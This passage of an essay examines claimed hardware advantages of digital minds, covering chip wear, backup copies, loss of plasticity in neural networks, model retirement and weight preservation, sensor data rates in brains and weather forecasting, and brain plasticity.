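*Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026) contrasts brains with silicon and copper, which it says hardly wear during computation and keep essentially the same properties for years. That is a fair description of how a chip behaves from the outside, but the materials inside it change all the time.

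The current in a chip's wires slowly carries metal atoms along with it, a process called electromigration. A gap that opens where atoms have left can break the wire, and a lump where they collect can touch the wire next to it. Engineers estimate the typical time to failure with Black's equation,

t = A J⁻ⁿ exp(E/kT),

where J is the current through each unit of the wire's cross-section, T the absolute temperature and E the energy an atom needs to move. A is a constant that depends on the wire, and n is usually between 1 and 2. If n is 2, halving the current makes the wire last four times as long. With a typical E for copper, about 0.9 electronvolts, cooling the wire from 95 to 85 °C roughly doubles its life.

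Transistors wear in other ways. The voltage that controls a transistor gradually breaks chemical bonds and traps charge in a very thin layer of insulation, so the transistor needs a higher voltage to switch on. Engineers call this bias temperature instability, because both voltage and heat make it worse. This increase grows roughly with the sixth root of time, so half of the ten-year total appears in the first two months. Part of it disappears when the voltage is off, which makes it the closest thing in a transistor to fatigue. Hot-carrier damage is more lasting. It occurs when some electrons crossing a transistor gain enough energy to break bonds at the edge of the insulation. This happens mostly while the transistor is switching, so a busy chip suffers more of this damage than an idle one.

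These changes slow a chip's transistors. If the transistors become too slow, signals no longer settle before the clock ticks and the chip records wrong values. Designers therefore run a new chip at a lower clock speed than it could handle, or a higher voltage than it needs, to leave room for wear. Users notice no decline while the chip stays within this margin, but once the margin is gone, the chip can start making errors without warning. A brain declines more gradually, with no comparable threshold at which its parts suddenly stop being good enough.

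It is hard to establish how long AI processors last in practice. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation on an American machine with 18,688 GPUs. Reliability depended on how well the cooling system removed heat from each GPU, and the operators had to replace many GPUs partway through because of faulty circuit boards. The GPUs dated from 2012 and used about a third as much power as current ones. In Llama 3's training, GPU faults caused about one interruption per ten GPU-years, but many such faults do no permanent damage.

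A widely repeated 2024 estimate that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years came from an unnamed Google engineer, and Google said it did not reflect the company's experience. Late in 2025 Amin Vahdat, who was in charge of Google's AI infrastructure, said the company's own AI chips were still fully in use after seven or eight years. The hardware lifetimes in company accounts can reflect obsolescence as well as wear. From 2025 Amazon assumed that some of its servers would last five years instead of six, citing the pace of AI development. Owners often scrap processors long before they wear out because newer ones do more work for the same electricity.

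### Moving a mind to new hardware

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that an AI's lifespan is not necessarily tied to that of its hardware. Hinton calls a digital model immortal for the same reason. If a processor lasts seven years, a mind that runs for a thousand years has to move to a new one about 140 times, each time by copying a file.

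The space probe Voyager 1 is a small example of a program outliving part of its hardware, but only because people were still maintaining it. NASA launched the probe in 1977, and in late 2023 it began to send back meaningless data because a memory chip had failed. Nobody could replace the chip, which was more than 24 billion kilometres away, so engineers split up the code it had held and moved the pieces to other parts of the memory. By April 2024 the probe was again sending usable data about its own condition.

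The same is true of stored copies. Suppose that someone keeps three copies of a mind in different places, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of being lost in any year. If nobody ever checks them, there is a 98 per cent chance that all three will be gone within a century. If someone checks them at regular intervals and replaces any that are missing, the mind is lost only if all three copies fail between two checks. With n checks, the chance of this is

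1 − (1 − q³)ⁿ,

where q is the chance that a given copy fails between one check and the next. For yearly checks, q is 0.05 and n is 100, so the chance is about 1.2 per cent. For monthly checks, q is 0.0043 and n is 1,200, and the chance falls to about 0.009 per cent. More frequent checks help because three failures are very unlikely to fall within the same short interval.

All of this assumes that the copies fail independently. The last column of the table adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an event that destroys all three at once.

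| Checks and repairs | Chance of loss in a century, independent copies | With a shared cause of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 98% | 98% |
| Yearly | 1.2% | 10.6% |
| Monthly | 0.009% | 9.5% |
| Daily | 0.00001% | 9.5% |

If a single event could destroy all the copies, checking them more than once a year makes almost no difference, and neither would adding a fourth or fifth copy exposed to the same event. Shared noise places the same kind of limit on a pool of neurons.

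A single cause can destroy several copies. In May 2024 Google accidentally deleted the cloud account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. UniSuper had kept its data in two regions in case of a disaster in either, but the deletion applied to both. UniSuper recovered with the help of backups at another company. Copies in different countries can likewise depend on one password, one software update or one company's solvency. Repair can also spread damage, because replacing a lost copy with a corrupted one leaves two corrupted copies. Archivists guard against this by storing each file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if any bit does.

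An intact file may also become useless if nothing can run it. Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?*, uses the programmers' term "bit rot" for software that stops working because its surroundings have changed and nobody has updated it. Someone has to maintain both the copies and a machine that can run them, or a program that imitates such a machine. A digital mind can outlast any particular chip, but only if an institution or the mind itself can do this maintenance.

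### Networks that stop learning

Preserving a mind's state prevents decay from outside, but learning could still make the mind less capable, even on perfect hardware. Researchers have long known that a network that learns new tasks tends to forget old ones. They gave less attention to whether it also becomes worse at learning, a problem called loss of plasticity.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) traces the evidence back to a 2017 experiment. A network that first learned from blurred photographs then learned the sharp versions less well than a network that had started with sharp ones. Over the next few years, researchers described similar effects under at least half a dozen names, including "primacy bias", "capacity loss" and "dormant neurons".

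*Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare and colleagues, 2024) gives the most thorough demonstration, following *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023). In one experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, such as lizards and guitars, then two other kinds, and so on through thousands of tasks, keeping its weights from one task to the next. The pairs came in random order, so later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones. With one training setting, the network's accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about as good as a linear network, the simplest kind. Other settings delayed the decline or made it worse.

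In a second experiment, a larger network learned to recognise a hundred kinds of object, adding five at a time. At the end it was about five percentage points less accurate than a new network trained on all hundred. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk while they changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. With a standard training method, the robot adapted well at first but then more and more poorly.

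One cause is that some units get stuck at zero. A common type of unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. If training pushes the weights so far that the sum is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero, and a small change to its weights makes no difference to the result. Training adjusts each weight according to the difference it makes, so it stops changing this unit's weights and the unit stays at zero permanently. Other causes include weights that grow very large and units that come to duplicate one another. A fresh network has small random weights, which give training many different directions in which to improve it, and long training gradually uses up this variety.

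Dohare and colleagues' remedy is to keep renewing a small part of the network. Their method, continual backpropagation, continually estimates how much each unit contributes to the units that follow. Every so often, it resets one of the least useful units to new random weights. The new unit's outgoing connections start at zero so that it does not disturb what the network already does, and it cannot be reset again until it has had time to learn. With this method, the networks showed no sign of losing plasticity in the experiments. A simpler method, which keeps weights small and adds a little random noise to them, also worked quite well.

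Researchers have also tried other ways to keep networks able to learn. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* proposes a method that gently pulls each weight back towards its value before training. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) proves that linear models, which only multiply their inputs by weights and add them up, keep their ability to learn indefinitely. But linear models can't represent most interesting rules, so the paper looks for networks that behave almost linearly but can also represent nonlinear rules. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle and colleagues, 2024) found that several causes operate independently, and that combining a remedy for each works better than using only one.

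Most of these networks are tiny by current standards, and it is less clear how far the result applies to language models. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) gave two versions of a model with about a billion weights the same further training to follow instructions. The version first trained on 3 trillion tokens ended up more than 2 per cent worse on several tests than the version first trained on 2.3 trillion. The longer-trained weights had become more sensitive, so changing them did more damage to existing abilities. This is partly a problem of forgetting rather than of learning, but the practical effect is similar for someone who wants the model to take on a new job.

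Developers avoid most of this by freezing a model's weights after training, but a frozen model learns nothing lasting from its work. To keep learning for centuries, a digital mind would need these remedies to work at a far larger scale and for far longer than anyone has tested.

### Would an upload grow old?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that uploads, which he calls ems, would decline in a similar way. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt, become inflexible as experience fits them to particular circumstances. He expects ems to be most productive at a subjective age of 50 or more. Within "a subjective few centuries", he expects, they could no longer compete with younger ems and would have to retire. Retired ems could run slowly, which would be cheap because the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed.

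Hanson argues in his Overcoming Bias post *More than death, fear decay* that owners can keep a car going indefinitely by replacing worn parts, because the parts are separate and the design stays the same. A firm, a legal system or a large program changes its own structure as it adapts, and the changes become so entangled that nobody can replace the old ones. Hanson gives machine learning as another example, since a system trained in one field is usually harder to train in a very different one. By this reasoning, a digital mind's chips could be replaced like car parts, but what it had learned would become entangled like the structure of an old firm.

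Bostrom also measures decay in "subjective time". An upload running at a thousand times human speed would live through forty subjective years in about two weeks, and three subjective centuries, in line with Hanson's estimate, in 110 days. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, also concludes that faster ems would mentally age faster.

Studying people can't easily tell us whether cognitive decline comes from ageing tissue or accumulated experience, because the two increase together. Mice provide some evidence that ageing tissue matters more. Laboratory mice become worse at learning at about two years old, although most have spent their lives in plain cages where very little happened. For experience to be the cause, a mouse would have to fill up with it thirty times faster than a person does, which seems implausible. Mice with more to explore also tend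 to decline less. Ordinary cognitive ageing therefore seems to come mainly from the body, in which case an upload need not suffer it. A programmer could leave out the gradual loss of fibres and spines, though a scan of a 70-year-old would include any losses that had already occurred.

Some of the decline may still come from experience. In *The Myth of Cognitive Decline*, Ramscar and colleagues (2014) used computer models of learning to argue that older people are slower to find a word partly because they know more words. An upload would inherit this kind of slowing on any hardware. Lemire doubts that the slowing has to be serious, since search engines do not slow down in proportion to the number of pages they cover, and people forget much of what they no longer use.

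In an essay replying to Hanson, Lemire offers Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, as his main counterexample. More than 14,000 programmers have contributed to its 20 million lines of code, and he considers it thousands of times more flexible than the original. He credits this partly to modularity, which lets programmers repair the sound driver without changing anything else. He argues that if updates wore software out, the most heavily updated programs would be the most fragile, but he sees the opposite. He expects old AIs to be better than young ones at most things.

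Linux is unusual, however, because programmers have abandoned most software of its age. It has received so much work partly because it was worth keeping. Hanson allows that some systems escape decay through enormous effort, and that generalist species have kept adapting for millions of years even though every animal in them grows old. Linux is like such a species, because its developers constantly discard old parts and choose among new ones. An upload's knowledge would be much harder to repair this way, because nobody could read it line by line.

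Lemire also complains that Hanson offers no mechanism for the decay. The experiments on loss of plasticity have since found one, at least for artificial networks. But resetting a few idle units was enough to prevent the decay in those networks, which is evidence against Hanson's further suggestion that there is no easy way to prevent it. We don't know whether a brain has idle units that an editor could safely reset. Hanson's figure of a few centuries is a guess based on firms and software, and we can't check it against human brains because none has lasted much beyond 120 years.

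Even if Hanson is right, the decline would be less final than human ageing. He expects ems to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. Somebody could therefore restart an inflexible em from a copy made at an earlier age, though it would lose what it had learned since. Hanson proposes replacing old ems with copies of new scans of young people. A society of uploads could then last indefinitely, although each member's working life would be limited.

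### Retired models

Companies already retire AI models, but not because the models wear out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later, on 5 January 2026. Its weights hadn't changed since its release, but newer models had overtaken it. Anthropic says in *Model deprecations* that it retires models to make room for new ones. The cost of keeping models in service rises roughly in proportion to their number, because each needs its own processors with the model loaded in memory, however many people use it.

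Storing a model is far cheaper than serving it. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a single hard drive. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of future models that it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview each model before retiring it and to keep a report with the weights. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, dates the announcement to 4 November, two months before Opus 3 retired. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the commitments as going further than anything he had seen from other developers, but also wanted practical ways to keep using old models.

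The company went further for Opus 3. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still choose the model and that others can apply for access through the programming interface. The company's reasons include the interests of users and researchers, and its uncertainty about whether models have welfare of their own. Anthropic does not promise to do the same for every model.

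Users can also change a developer's plans. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many users complained.

If a promise to look after a model lasts only as long as the company that made it, bankruptcy could end the care of every copy at once. That makes bankruptcy a shared cause of loss in the sense of the table above. Models with openly published weights are safer in this respect, because thousands of people in many countries may have downloaded them for different reasons, and the developer could not delete all those copies.

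## What would millions of extra sensors add?

Bostrom's third claim is that adding millions of sensors could increase the flow of data into a machine intelligence. People already have millions of sensors. Each human eye contains about 6 million cones, the receptors for colour and fine detail, and around 100 million rods, which work in dim light. The nose has several million receptor cells of some 400 kinds. Hearing and touch use far fewer. Most of what we hear passes through about 3,500 hair cells in each ear, and about 17,000 nerve fibres carry touch signals from the palm and fingers of each hand. If the number of receptors determined how much a mind could take in, a few million more would add little to what people already have.

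### From a billion bits a second to ten

According to Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), a single cone can transmit about 270 bits a second, which adds up to 1.6 billion bits a second for all the cones in one eye. The optic nerve, which carries the eye's output to the brain, has only about a million fibres. If each fired 50 spikes a second, with 2 bits per spike, the nerve would carry 100 million bits a second. Zheng and Meister treat this as an upper limit because the fibres need strong stimuli to fire that fast.

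Other estimates are lower. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites measurements in guinea pigs, where the cells that form the optic nerve each transmitted an average of 13 or 21 bits a second, depending on their type. At those rates, a million human fibres would carry 13 to 21 million bits a second. *The restless brain* puts the total at one million bits a second. Milosavljevic, Storchi and colleagues (2018), in *Photoreceptive retinal ganglion cells control the information rate of the optic nerve*, found that brighter surroundings make the fibres fire more and convey more information.

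Behaviour is much slower still. Zheng and Meister estimate that people act at a rate of about 10 bits a second, which they define as

I = H(A) − H(A|C).

H(A) is the uncertainty about what a person will do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything that has happened so far, and is counted as noise. A choice among eight equally likely actions, made without error, carries 3 bits. An expert typist produces about ten characters a second. A random letter would carry nearly 5 bits, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that pressing a key slightly harder adds no information, because it doesn't change the text.

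Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for many other activities.

| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Ten bits per second is thus a round number for a range from about 5 to 50. The figure for speech is also somewhat too high, because it doesn't account for much of the redundancy in language. Errors of this size hardly matter, because the cones supply information about a hundred million times faster than people act on it.

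A more serious objection is that these tasks leave out most of what a body does. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. The brain-implant company Paradromics has put a number on this. If 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions, and a description of the body's posture updates ten times a second, it needs

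14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits a second.

This figure is too high for information in Zheng and Meister's sense because it treats every joint as independent of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier, whereas a walker's knees and ankles repeat nearly the same cycle at every step. But somebody crossing rough ground makes many small corrections to avoid falling, and none of the tasks in the table involves such corrections. Zheng and Meister's estimate is therefore much more convincing for deliberate action than for everything a brain controls.

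A person may still need many receptors despite a low rate of action. Braking for a child is a very simple decision, but the child could appear anywhere in the driver's view. Machines also need plenty of input for simple decisions. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, an image-recognition network that reduces a 1.2-million-bit picture to one of a thousand labels, worth about 10 bits.

People lack the ability to pursue several things at once. A guest at a party hears every nearby conversation but can follow only one. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between input and behaviour would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, and that almost nothing is known about why they can't. More microphones wouldn't help the guest follow a second conversation. They would help a machine with enough processors to transcribe all the conversations at once, but much of its advantage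 would come from the processors.

### A million thermometers

Extra sensors can reduce the error in measuring one quantity, cover more places, or detect something that no existing sensor responds to. Reducing error is the least promising of these uses because sensors, like neurons, can share noise that averaging doesn't remove.

Suppose that a room contains N thermometers. Each has its own random error of 1 degree, and all share a calibration error of 0.1 degrees because the same factory set them against the same faulty standard. The typical error of their average is

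√(1²/N + 0.1²).

The error is 0.14 degrees with 100 thermometers and 0.10 degrees with a million, and adding more from that factory will not reduce it further. A single instrument accurate to 0.05 degrees would do better than the million, and would be even more useful as a standard for recalibrating them.

The million thermometers would be more useful spread across a city. The shared error makes every street seem warmer or cooler by the same amount, so it cancels out when we compare streets. The city's measured average temperature would still be wrong by 0.1 degrees, but the map of hot and cool streets could be excellent.

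### Observing the whole atmosphere

Weather forecasting depends on wide coverage, because the air that will be over a city in five days may now be over an ocean. *From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives around 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control. Most come from some 90 satellite instruments. Forecasters reject faulty readings, and they thin out dense satellite data because neighbouring readings tend to share errors.

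To estimate the state of the atmosphere, the system starts with a short forecast from a few hours earlier and uses these observations to correct it, a process called data assimilation. In the simplest case, the correction is a weighted average. If the forecast gives 15 degrees with a typical error of 1 degree, and an instrument gives 17 degrees with a typical error of 2 degrees, the forecast gets four times the weight, and the best estimate is 15.4 degrees with a typical error of 0.89 degrees. The new reading reduces the typical error by only about a tenth because the forecast already includes information from earlier observations.

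Some readings make a forecast worse. Hu's *On methods for assessment of the value of observations* (2025) attributes this to random errors in the observations and to flaws in how forecasting systems combine them. Gelaro and colleagues (2010) compared three forecasting systems and found that only a small majority of the observations improved the forecast. The benefit comes from tens of millions of readings that each help slightly.

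Forecasters measure how much a type of instrument helps by rerunning old forecasts without its data. Researchers at ECMWF did this for a 2026 memorandum, covering two three-month periods. They tested two forecasting systems, one based on the physics of the atmosphere and one that had learned from past weather. Both started from the same physics-based estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Removing the measurements from weather stations, balloons, ships and aircraft worsened forecasts most in the northern hemisphere. In the southern hemisphere, which has more ocean and fewer stations, the largest loss came from removing satellite microwave readings.

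The AI system was more accurate. With all the observations, its errors in the middle and upper troposphere were mostly 10 to 25 per cent smaller than the other system's. It also tended to lose more accuracy when observations were missing, and in the tropics the percentage increase in its errors could be twice as large. One likely reason is that a better model adds less error of its own, so errors in the starting point matter more. Another is that the missing observations made the input unlike the data the system had learned from.

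Better data can cause the same trouble. When ECMWF tested an upgrade that made the estimate of the current state more accurate, the AI system's forecasts at first got significantly worse. The developers had to train it further on the improved estimates before it could benefit from them. A digital mind with a trained network would probably face this problem whenever somebody improved its sensors or gave it new ones.

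Adding more instruments of the same kind can keep helping even when there are already many. In radio occultation, a satellite receives signals that navigation satellites have sent through the atmosphere. The air bends these signals by an amount that depends on its temperature and humidity, so the bending can be used to work out a vertical profile of both. Forecasting centres typically have 8,000 to 12,000 profiles a day. *Impact Study of Increased Radio Occultation Observations during the ROMEX Period* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used data from September 2022 to compare forecasts made with no profiles, 8,000, 20,000 and 35,000 a day. The extra profiles improved forecasts for up to five days ahead, and the benefit of adding more showed no sign of reaching a limit.

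However, the improvement grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of profiles, so each doubling added roughly the same gain. Going from 8,000 to 35,000 profiles a day took 27,000 more, and gaining as much again would take about 118,000 more. The thermometers reached a ceiling because they all measured the same air with the same bias. Radio occultation samples different air each time and needs no bias correction, and forecasters use it as a standard for correcting other satellite data.

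Adding a new kind of signal may be more useful than collecting more of an old one. Modigliani and colleagues write that forecasting systems still need more information about wind. The European satellite Aeolus demonstrated this need by measuring wind with a laser for four years. ECMWF has also begun to use radar data from another satellite that show the vertical structure of clouds across the globe. AlphaGalileo's *World first as ECMWF brings cloud radar data into its global forecasting* describes this as the first operational use of such data. Microwave instruments had already provided some information about cloud structure, but less than radar does.

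### Forecasts from raw observations

Most AI forecasting systems rely on a physics-based model to combine observations. Sarah Dance of the University of Reading explains that observations alone can't describe the weather at every point on the globe, so forecasters use such a model to fill the gaps. Newer systems are designed to learn the whole process, which makes them closer to the machine Bostrom describes, one that takes in sensor data directly.

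The best-known example is Aardvark Weather, which Vaughan, Markou and colleagues presented in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (2024). A later version appeared in *Nature* in 2025. One network estimates the atmosphere's current state from raw observations, a second predicts how that state will change, and a third produces forecasts for particular weather stations. In the 2024 version, Aardvark used about 8 per cent of the observations available to ordinary systems. On a coarse grid, it beat GFS, the main American global forecast, for several quantities, including surface temperature. It had larger errors than ECMWF's physics-based forecast for the first few days, but matched or beat it on some quantities after five to eight days. A full forecast took about a second on four GPUs, while ECMWF's physics-based system takes around 1,000 machine-hours on a supercomputer.

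The 8 per cent figure understates how much Aardvark depends on the other observations. Many instruments have not been running long enough to provide sufficient training data, so Vaughan and colleagues first trained the networks on a reconstruction of past weather going back to 1979. ECMWF had made this reconstruction with a physics-based model and a much larger set of observations. The published results for weather stations also need confirmation. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that its authors could not reproduce them with the developers' released weights.

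The same paper lists the size of each data source in Aardvark's archive, which totals about 0.73 terabytes. Satellites account for nearly all of it, including 296 gigabytes from one infrared instrument. Weather stations, ships and balloons together make up 38 gigabytes, or 5 per cent. Yet ECMWF's northern forecasts depended most on measurements of this kind, together with those from aircraft. A mind that judged its sensors by how much data they produced would be badly wrong about their value.

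ECMWF's GraphDOP learns to forecast weather from observations alone, without a reconstruction of past weather. *GraphDOP* (2024) reports skilful forecasts up to five days ahead. In *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) examined which observations a forecast depends on by keeping the model's weights fixed and calculating how much the forecast would change if each input changed slightly. For a storm that hit Ireland in November 2022, the forecast of air pressure over Ireland a day ahead depended mainly on satellite readings just to the west. Two and three days ahead, it depended on readings progressively farther out over the Atlantic, which a denser network of sensors in Ireland would not have supplied.

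*Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) warns that systems relying entirely on observations could be vulnerable to interruptions and changes in instrument calibration, and that parts of the Earth remain poorly covered. If observations are interrupted, a physics-based model can carry on for a while from its last estimate.

### Why physicists throw most of their data away

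The two largest detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, each have around a hundred million sensor channels, far more than Bostrom's "millions". When the collider is running, bunches of protons cross inside each detector 40 million times a second, with dozens of collisions at each crossing. A record of one crossing takes up about a megabyte, so storing every record from one detector would fill two 20-terabyte hard drives every second.

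A selection system called the trigger decides which data to keep and permanently discards the rest. In its first stage, custom electronics check a rough version of the data from some parts of the detector for signs of interesting particles, such as a large amount of energy in one place. They have about 4 microseconds, because the detector's temporary memory can hold only the latest 160 or so crossings. About 100,000 crossings a second pass this stage. A large group of computers then examines each of these in more detail and keeps a few thousand a second for permanent storage.

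This works because most collisions produce familiar particles, while only about one in a billion produces a Higgs boson. But the physicists have to decide in advance what might be interesting. If a new particle left traces that no selection rule covered, the trigger would delete it every time, even if the detector recorded it thousands of times. To reduce this risk, the team that runs the CMS detector added a small neural network to the first stage, trained to recognize ordinary crossings and pick out unusual ones. The LHCb detector, which produces less data per crossing, no longer has a first stage and sends every crossing to a few hundred GPUs. Better computing lets its physicists decide later what to delete, but they still have to delete most of the data.

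An eye reduces the signal from its cones at least tenfold before passing it on. Any digital mind with enough sensors would also have to reduce its data, and the more it collected, the more it would have to discard before it could know what was important.

### What it costs to feed an AI model

Multimodal models, which take in pictures and sound as well as text, first convert their input into tokens. For Gemini models up to version 2.5, Google counted 258 tokens per video frame, at a default of one frame per second, and 32 tokens per second of sound. At that rate, a camera with a microphone fills a context of a million tokens in 57 minutes, and a hundred of them fill it in 34 seconds. Later models use fewer tokens per frame by default but lose some detail.

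A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for every weight that it uses. If it uses 100 billion weights, one camera with a microphone requires

290 × 2 × 10¹¹ ≈ 6 × 10¹³

operations a second. An H100 processor running at full speed could handle about 34 such cameras, and a million would need some 29,000 processors. One frame a second is also very little. A car could cross the whole picture between two frames, and ordinary video at 30 frames a second would multiply the cost by up to 30.

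In the standard design, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones in its context, so doubling the number of cameras, and therefore of tokens, quadruples the number of comparisons. Developers can skip many of these comparisons, but the model may then miss a connection between two distant streams. Finding such connections is one of the main reasons to put many streams into the same model.

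Specialised networks need much less computation. The version of GraphDOP that Laloyaux and colleagues studied has about 58 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as the model in this calculation, and it ran on a single GPU. A network like this could process the raw data and pass only its outputs to a general model. That seems the most practical way to give an AI system millions of sensors, but the general model would then get its information second-hand, much as a person does from a weather forecast.

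### People use instruments too

Human institutions built all the sensor systems described above, and people already get the results. For example, anyone with a phone can benefit from satellites that measure microwaves, which people can't perceive. The fair comparison is therefore between a machine that takes in sensor data directly and a person with good instruments and software.

Researchers have also tried to feed sensor data into people more directly. *Vision Substitution by Tactile Image Projection* (Bach-y-Rita et al., 1969) describes a dental chair with 400 small vibrators in its back that reproduced the picture from a television camera. With training, blind people who controlled the camera learned to recognise everyday objects. Another device turns each picture into a second or two of sound, with pitch representing height and loudness representing brightness. Striem-Amit, Guendelman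 and Amedi (2012) tested how sharply trained users who had been blind from birth could see with it. The best reached 20/200, meaning that they could make out at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can make out at 200. This is remarkable for hearing, but it is still very poor vision, and it is slow because each picture takes a second or two to play.

Adding an entirely new sense is harder to assess. In *Beyond Sensory Substitution* (2005), Nagel and colleagues had four volunteers spend six weeks wearing a belt that always vibrated on the side facing north. Some of their navigation test results improved, and two of the four said that their sense of space had changed in a way they found hard to describe. Four people are too few to show how common this is. Thomson, Carra and Nicolelis (2013) gave rats a new sense by connecting an infrared detector to the part of the brain that processes touch.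 Within about a month, the rats could find infrared lights they could not otherwise see.

All these devices use a sense the wearer already has. A belt takes up some of the wearer's sense of touch, and a device that turns pictures into sound makes it harder to listen to anything else. Zheng and Meister therefore think it a mistake to send raw images to people who can act on only a few bits a second. They suggest having a computer recognise what is in front of a blind person and describe it aloud. They point out that after decades of work on electronic retinal implants, all the patients were still legally blind.

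A newer implant has done better. Holz and colleagues (2025) reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 26 of 32 patients who had lost their central vision to an eye disease could read significantly smaller letters a year after receiving a chip with 378 pixels. Glasses with a camera magnify the text and project it onto the chip. The result weakens Zheng and Meister's case against implants, but it does not suggest that people need huge numbers of new sensors, because a few hundred in the right place were enough to help.

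One advantage of direct intake over reading a screen is that a machine can react faster. A person needs about a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and the first stage of the collider's trigger decides 50,000 times faster. Fast reactions are essential for controlling a machine or a power grid, although a simple automatic controller can provide them without a mind.

A screen also shows what its designers thought would matter. A forecast of rain doesn't show whether one of the satellites had picked up an odd signal over the Pacific. A machine with access to the raw readings could go back and look, if nobody had deleted them. The machine could also change how it processes the readings. After training Aardvark's networks separately, Vaughan and colleagues trained them together to predict temperature or wind one day ahead in a particular region. The errors in temperature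 fell by a further 3 per cent in the United States and 6 per cent in Europe, West Africa and the Pacific, and the errors in wind speed by 1 or 2 per cent in most regions. By comparison, a recent upgrade to ECMWF's physics-based system improved its surface forecasts by 2 to 6 per cent and took a large team more than a year. The joint training helped because the network that processes the observations could learn to preserve the information that improved the final forecast. People can benefit from this kind of improvement, since people trained Aardvark, but they can't adjust their own eyes and visual cortex in the same way for each new question.

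A faithful upload couldn't take in the views from a million cameras at once. Its emulated visual system would be built to receive signals from about a million fibres in each optic nerve, and it would still attend to one thing at a time. The cameras would give it a million pictures to choose from. To take in more at once, it would need new brain modules to process the extra data, which Sotala and Bostrom both count as a separate advantage from the sensors.

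## How does reconfigurable hardware compare with the brain's wiring?

Bostrom's last hardware claim is that a machine might rearrange its circuits for each new task, whereas much of a brain's architecture is fixed from birth or changes only slowly. Whether this is an advantage depends on how fixed brains are and on what a machine could gain from new circuits but not from a new program.

### How fast does a brain change?

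The fastest changes affect the strength of synapses. A burst of spikes can strengthen or weaken a synapse for anything from milliseconds to minutes, and a lasting change can begin within minutes. Under the best-known rule, which goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron repeatedly helps the receiving one to fire. Homeostatic changes scale the strength of a neuron's synapses up or down together over hours or days, which keeps the neuron's overall activity within a workable range.

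Dendritic spines take longer to grow and disappear. When mice learn to reach for food, new spines appear in their motor cortex within about an hour of training, but many of these soon vanish, and most of an adult's older spines last for months. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom says the details of synaptic connections change over days, which is reasonable for spines but much too slow for synaptic strength. A new spine can connect a neuron to an axon that already passes close by, but it can't bring in signals from a distant part of the brain that has no axon nearby.

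Myelin changes over days and weeks, which alters the timing of signals but not where they go. In one experiment, the white matter of adults who practised juggling for six weeks changed, though a scan can't show whether the change was in myelin or something else.

The brain's long-range wiring changes least. Most axons that link distant regions grow before birth, and afterwards the brain mainly removes them. A monkey loses about 70 per cent of the fibres between the two halves of its brain in the months after birth. In adults, severed axons in the brain or spinal cord hardly regrow, which is why spinal injuries are usually permanent.

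Scientists disagree about whether adults grow new neurons. In 2013, Spalding and colleagues used traces of carbon from nuclear weapons tests to estimate that each adult hippocampus gains about 700 neurons a day. In 2018, Sorrells and colleagues looked for young neurons in preserved tissue and found none in adults, but another group found thousands that same year. In 2025, Dumitru and colleagues found dividing precursor cells in some adult brains, which favours the view that growth continues in at least some people. Even 700 a day would add only about 0.03 per cent to the brain's neurons in fifty years, so the dispute matters more for theories of memory than for how far a brain can rebuild itself.

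Fixed wiring still allows flexible behaviour. Someone sorting cards by colour can switch to shape as soon as the rules change, taking a few tenths of a second longer on the first card. The brain does this by changing which signals have the most effect, much as a processor does different work under different programs.

### Critical periods

Experience shapes some brain circuits far more strongly during a limited phase early in life, called a critical period, than later. According to *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023), circuits change more easily then because the mechanisms that normally stabilize them, such as inhibitory neurons, have not yet matured.

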